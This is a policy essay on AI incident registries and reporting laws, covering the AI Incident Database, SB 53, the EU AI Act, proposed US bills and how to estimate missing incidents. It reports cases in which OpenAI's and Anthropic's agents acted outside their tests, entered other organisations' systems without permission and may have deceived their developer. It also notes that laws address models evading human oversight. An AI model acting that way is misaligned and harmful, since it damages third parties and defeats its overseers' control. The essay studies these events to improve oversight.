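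A registry could go further by requiring developers who are considering a model version for release to register every test of it for the dangers named in their safety policies. They could still cite an earlier or unplanned test, but the registry would label it "exploratory" so that readers gave it less weight.

Even this wider duty would not cover the coding and mathematics scores that persuade customers to buy. Exaggerating those scores does less harm than understating a danger, and leaderboards can address some of the exaggeration by publishing the number of variants.

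More seriously, if each test left a public record, developers might run fewer of the tests likely to produce alarming results. In the filing inequality, registration adds to exposure, which a developer can reduce by not looking for problems. A short list of compulsory tests for each danger would limit this, since a developer that skipped one would have an overdue entry. The list would need revising every few months as tests stopped being useful, and government institutes are probably better placed to do that than the developers who have to pass the tests.

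## A registry of AI incidents

Evaluations mostly find the failures that testers look for, and other failures are discovered only when an AI system goes wrong in use. Companies rarely report these incidents to a public registry, so the main collections depend on journalists to find them.

### Turning news into records

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020. Anyone can send its editors a link to a news story or other public document. The editors decide whether it describes a new incident, adds evidence about an old one or falls outside the database's scope. They give each new incident a number and file later reports of the same event under that number. By early 2025 the database held more than 750 incidents, supported by over 3,000 reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues.

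The scope covers any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system, so editors don't have to prove an allegation before recording it. The system doesn't have to malfunction either. *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, the database's front page, features incident 1697, in which a former police officer in California reportedly used a licence-plate reader to track a woman and her partners.

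The database's yearly total depends partly on how its staff decide what counts as one incident. Dutch officials wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The database treats this as one incident, but each family's case could be a separate one, and it is unclear when the algorithm began to cause harm or when the harm ended. Car crashes pose a similar problem, because several may involve the same driving software and the news stories give no technical details to tell them apart. The staff have proposed recording such repeats as "variants" of a known incident.

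News stories also leave out facts that engineers would want, such as the exact version of the system. Paeth and colleagues warn that even compulsory reports would have gaps, because a developer may not have kept the relevant logs, and nobody can be sure what would have happened without the AI. To show this uncertainty, one set of labels for the database marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential". When Paeth and colleagues wrote, researchers had applied those labels to only 188 incidents, about a quarter of the total.

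### Paying for a popular free database

The database had more than 5,000 reports by January 2026 and over 400,000 active users in 2025, according to *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026). McGregor founded the database and leads the Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs it. In November 2025, visitors transferred enough data to download the whole collection almost 80,000 times, and in December the traffic exceeded what the servers could handle for free. Because the data is free, extra visitors raise costs but not income.

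McGregor doubts that philanthropy is suited to maintenance, although he invites funders to prove him wrong. Many grant-funded scientific databases have closed, which suggests he has reason to worry. He is looking for sponsors among companies that sell advice and software for managing AI risks. Some already buy Google ads on searches for the database, so they evidently value its audience.

Sponsors will get early access to data and direct input into the database's development. Selling these benefits is reasonable, but a sponsor could have clients whose failures belong in the database. The Collaborative could reduce this conflict of interest by publishing sponsors' requests and letting only the editors decide what counts as an incident.

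The AI Incident Database's blog suggests that upkeep has varied. The staff published no roundups of new incidents for the second half of 2023, resumed monthly ones in 2024, then moved to every two months and, in late 2025, to every three. They may be publishing roundups less often because they are short of time, but they haven't stopped adding records. The incident numbers have more than doubled since Paeth and colleagues counted.

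### Two other collections with the same blind spot

The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository also draws on public reports. Because it includes controversies, it can list a disputed system before anyone has shown that it caused harm. That makes it useful as an early warning but less suitable for counting injuries. Like the AI Incident Database, it needs people to read and describe each case, so its editors can fall behind when the number of news stories rises.

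The OECD runs a monitor that uses software to find and classify news stories about AI incidents and hazards (events that could lead to harm). Software can process far more articles than a few editors can. But it may count a new article about an old event as a new incident, so people still have to check how well it sorts the articles.

Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reported that incidents in the OECD's data rose by almost 50% between April and October 2025. Some of that rise probably reflects more harm, since more people were using AI, and some may reflect greater interest among journalists. The data don't show how much each contributed.

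All three collections therefore over-represent incidents that the press covers. A fake video of a politician can make the news within hours, while a failure inside a company may never reach a reporter. A fourth collection of news stories would do little to change that.

### Why companies keep their records to themselves

McGregor always hoped companies and governments would contribute to a shared collection. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), written after eight years of work, he explained why they mostly haven't. A person suing for damages has to show harm. A company's own account of how its product hurt somebody would help prove it, and a court could order the company to hand that account over.

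He points to a trial in March 2026 in which a jury found Meta and Google liable for social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits waiting on the outcome. Many companies collect complaints and bug reports, and engineers learn some of the same lessons from them, but the companies avoid calling them harms or incidents.

Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national incident database, told Bloomberg Government that reporting can reduce a company's risk in court by helping it show that it acted responsibly. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, said it could open companies to lawsuits. Both can be right, because a record helps a company that fixed the problem and hurts one that knew about it and did nothing. Lawyers have to advise on whether to write the record before they know which kind of company theirs will turn out to be, so caution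 is understandable.

McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to their liability. This could make a company's own products safer, but its competitors would learn nothing from the incident and could repeat the mistake. Under the filing inequality, a shared report mostly benefits others, while the filer bears the exposure.

### Should governments start with security?

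McGregor advises governments to collect reports of AI security incidents first and add other harms later. Governments already know how to collect security data, as with the CVE list of software flaws, and companies broadly accept that sharing it helps everyone. But a government list of harmful products can increase the liability of powerful companies, which will fight it.

A bill in the US House of Representatives takes a similar approach. Two Democrats and a Republican introduced H.R. 9333, U.S. Congress' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), on 18 June. Under a revised text, U.S. Congress' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), NIST would support voluntary reporting of AI "flaws", meaning conditions that let a system break a safety or security policy, whether or not they have harmed anyone. NIST would set up a national database of flaws or extend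 an existing one.

The bill would do less about incidents. NIST would bring together companies, researchers and others to agree on definitions and consider whether voluntary tracking would be useful and worth the cost, then report to Congress within three years. The revised text provides no money or protection from lawsuits. NIST already can't keep up with its vulnerability database, so giving it another database without more staff seems unwise.

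A more basic objection to starting with security is that it would leave out cases with no security breach, such as those of a teenager who died after talking to a chatbot and the Dutch parents. The people affected would have to wait for the second stage, which might never come. McGregor himself warns that security methods fit other kinds of incident badly, so a system built for security might need rebuilding before it could cover them.

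Calling something a security incident also doesn't keep it out of court. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in 2026, California's attorney general investigated, and the Los Angeles Times reported in November that the state had sued. McGregor may well be right about what Congress will accept, but a voluntary list of flaws shouldn't delay compulsory reports of deaths and serious injuries, which are easier to define than many of the bill's terms.

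### What developers must report

Several compulsory schemes already exist or are about to start. The table compares them with another American bill, H.R. 9477.

| Scheme | Deadline | What developers must report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Critical safety incidents | The Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases |
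| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Critical safety incidents, with the same definition | The state's AI oversight office |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | Serious incidents, such as deaths or serious harm to health or property | The European Commission's AI Office |
| H.R. 9477, proposed | 7 days after discovery | Certain dangerous incidents, including attempts by a model to evade human oversight | The US Commerce Department |

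The American state laws set a high threshold for a critical safety incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois recognise the same four kinds. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if it does so outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

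A Californian report can also be very short. SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires a report to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. It doesn't require the model's version, the cause of the failure or any changes the developer has made since.

The public will learn even less, because SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests. State officials may send the reports to legislators and the governor, but according to CalMatters (2025), they may remove parts first. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary that combines the reports and omits names.

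Nobody outside the government can therefore say how many reports California has received. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying, according to Mission Local. If the state has received no reports, that might mean that no incident met the threshold or that companies ignored the law. Quarterly statements from companies that they had no incidents to report would help to distinguish the two, provided that a company could be penalized for a false one.

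H.R. 9477 would set a lower threshold. PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026) says the bill would also cover unauthorised access to model weights and threats involving biological or chemical weapons. The Commerce Department would have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious threats. But American legislation is moving slowly. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

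### The rules meet a real case

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had acted outside their tests and entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. The best-known case involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. The table shows how slowly information about OpenAI's agents reached other people.

| When in 2026 | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detected irregular activity by its agents |
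| 16 July | Hugging Face told the public that an AI agent had broken in |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public that its own models were responsible |
| 10 August | A California official told legislators that the event had not met the state's reporting threshold |
| Late August | Outside researchers, including METR, published an investigation that OpenAI had allowed |
| September | Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to an earlier event in May, at a German website |

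KQED reported that Hugging Face, the victim, detected and stopped the break-in days before OpenAI connected the incident to its own testing. A law that counts its reporting deadline from when the developer discovers an incident can do little about incidents the developer hasn't noticed.

California's deadline didn't matter because the state decided that the event didn't qualify. Arnold and Llerena thought the law arguably didn't apply, but considered it a close question. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, and their test wasn't designed to produce an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York's 72-hour deadline wouldn't have mattered even if it had been in force, because New York uses the same definition.

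Arnold and Llerena also argue that the threshold is circular. Officials often need details of an event to judge whether it involved deception or increased the risk, but the developer has to send those details only if it did. Under SB 53, the developer makes that judgment first and has an interest in the result.

It is less clear what Europe's rules required. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face event was reportable but that similar events in future might not be. OpenAI filed a serious-incident report, although Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, questions whether the EU AI Act required it. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that some lawyers say a research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the Act's scope.

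A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI did not file a formal report about another event, the RubyGems incident (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv noted that the Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. If a company reports one event and not another under the same rule, outsiders can't easily tell whether it broke the law or read an unclear definition differently.

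Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the EU AI Office demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic because it considered their voluntary disclosures insufficient. It asked about the Hugging Face case and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

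Voluntary disclosure produced a lot of information, some of it embarrassing to OpenAI, but OpenAI set limits on what was disclosed. The outside researchers could examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, even though OpenAI had noticed something irregular in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. A regulator with the power to demand records could have asked about both.

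OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed (Constantin, 2026). Whatever its motives, the request makes commercial sense. Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that say nothing, so a company that has disclosed its failures gains if its competitors must do the same. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) also lists fuller reporting of serious incidents to the government among California's remaining tasks.

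The public cases were a small part of the total. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relays an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and possibly others had recorded at least tens of thousands of incidents involving agents. Most were not known to have caused harm outside the companies, so many would not belong on a list of serious events. But other developers could learn from them as near misses.

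### Estimating how many incidents are missing

Capture-recapture, the method that researchers use to check cancer registries, can also give a rough total for incidents. Suppose one database has 200 incidents for a year, another has 150, and 60 appear in both:

estimated total = 200 × 150 ÷ 60 = 500

Together the databases list 290 different incidents (200 + 150 − 60), so about 210 of the estimated 500 are missing from both. With lists this small, chance alone gives the estimate a margin of error of about 80.

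The formula works only if the lists are independent, and two databases that rely on the news aren't. Suppose the press covered 500 incidents that year and missed another 1,500. If each database picked its incidents independently from the 500, they would still have about 60 in common, and the formula would still give 500. That is an estimate of how many incidents reached the news, a quarter of the true total of 2,000.

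The estimate can be too low even for incidents in the news, because both sets of editors are more likely to notice big stories. Suppose 100 of the 500 were front-page stories, and each database recorded 90 of them. The first database would then have 110 of the 400 smaller stories, and the second would have 60. They would share about 81 big stories and 16 or 17 small ones, about 97 in all. The formula would then give a total of only about 310 instead of 500.

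Matching errors can instead make the estimate too high. If one database records the Dutch scandal as a single incident and another lists it under several headings, a researcher may overlook the match. Missing 15 of the 60 true matches would raise the estimate from 500 to 667.

A better second list would come from a source that doesn't depend on journalists, such as insurance claims, hospital records or complaints to regulators. For failures inside AI companies, an auditor could take a random sample of a developer's logs and check how many of the incidents in the sample had reached any registry. This might be the only way to estimate coverage of near misses.

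### A design in two parts

The Future Society has suggested making reports of the most serious events compulsory and reports of near misses voluntary. This split is sensible for the same reasons that American aviation handles accidents and near misses separately. The table shows one way to run both parts.

| | Serious events | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Who files | Developers, by law | Employees, developers and business customers, by choice |
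| Operator | A regulator that can demand logs and impose fines | A research institute with no power to punish anyone |
| Timing | A short notice within 72 hours and a full report within 30 days | At any time, with a quarterly summary of repeated minor events |
| Legal protection | Secrecy only for trade secrets and security details | Courts and employers can't use the report against the filer |
| Funding | Compulsory fees from large developers | A fixed share of the same fees, under a five-year contract |
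| Feedback | A written response saying whether the case is closed | A reply within ten working days and a monthly bulletin |
| Public release | A summary within 60 days that names the developer and model version | Unnamed warnings as soon as possible and full data once a year |

The compulsory part should require reports based on facts that a developer can establish quickly. These could include a death, a serious injury, damage above a set amount, the theft of a model's weights, or an AI system entering somebody else's computers without permission. Officials could decide later whether the model had deceived anyone. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face case within three days of linking the case to its own models. A regulator might have learned of the event at the German website in May, if OpenAI understood at the time what had happened.

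A company dealing with an emergency shouldn't have to spend its first three days writing a long report. Arnold and Llerena suggest that it file a simple notice first and give the details once it has the problem under control. The full report should give the model version, the cause, how the company discovered the event and what it has changed. If a large developer had no serious events in a quarter, it should file a report saying so.

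The reports should go to an existing regulator where possible, and one form should satisfy several governments. SB 53 already allows California to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule. If Congress adopted one, a developer could file once instead of sending slightly different accounts to three states.

A near-miss scheme needs an operator that filers don't fear, which is why the FAA handed its own scheme to NASA. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a voluntary national reporting hub, probably at NIST. NIST doesn't punish AI companies, which helps, but it would do better to hire a university or research institute for the daily work. The revised H.R. 9333 would allow this for its database of flaws. The AI Incident Database's editors have the most relevant experience, but they publish companies' names, so the confidential scheme would need separate staff.

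Since companies mainly fear lawsuits, Congress would have to pass a law that keeps near-miss reports out of court. American hospitals have had similar protection since 2005 for certain safety reports they send to approved organisations. The AI law should protect the report but not the underlying logs and emails, so that a company couldn't hide evidence by attaching it to a form.

This protection can keep useful evidence from victims. Suppose a developer reports a near miss in March but doesn't fix the fault, and someone dies as a result in June. The March report would be strong evidence that the developer knew of the danger, but the family couldn't use it. They could still ask for the logs and question employees, and without the protection the developer might never have written the report. That tradeoff is reasonable for near misses but not for events that have already caused serious harm,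 which is another reason to keep the two parts separate.

Developers might try to pass off a serious event as a near miss to gain the protection. Clear triggers would make this harder. The institute could also return any report that meets a trigger, warn the filer that the 72-hour deadline applies, and offer no protection for it. Auditors who sample the logs would catch some cases that nobody filed.

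The volume of reports looks manageable. If developers sent 30,000 near misses a year and each took half an hour to read, the work would take 15,000 hours, or about nine full-time analysts. But most of the reports would probably describe the same few problems. If developers grouped them into 1,000 patterns and reported how often each occurred, the work would need only about three analysts, even at five hours per pattern. Arnold and Llerena also favour letting companies combine reports, partly so that companies aren't punished for looking for problems.

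The institute should reply to everyone who files, because lack of feedback was the barrier to reporting that Australian hospital staff mentioned most. It should tell them whether other companies have seen the same failure and what fixed it. Developers can't get that information from their own logs, so these replies would give them a reason to file again.

The news-based databases would still be useful once official reports existed. Each year, a researcher could compare the regulator's public summaries with the AI Incident Database, ask developers about any serious event that appeared only in the news, and use the overlap to estimate how many serious events were missing from both. The two lists wouldn't be fully independent, because a developer is more likely to report an event that a journalist has already found, but they would be more independent than two collections of news stories.
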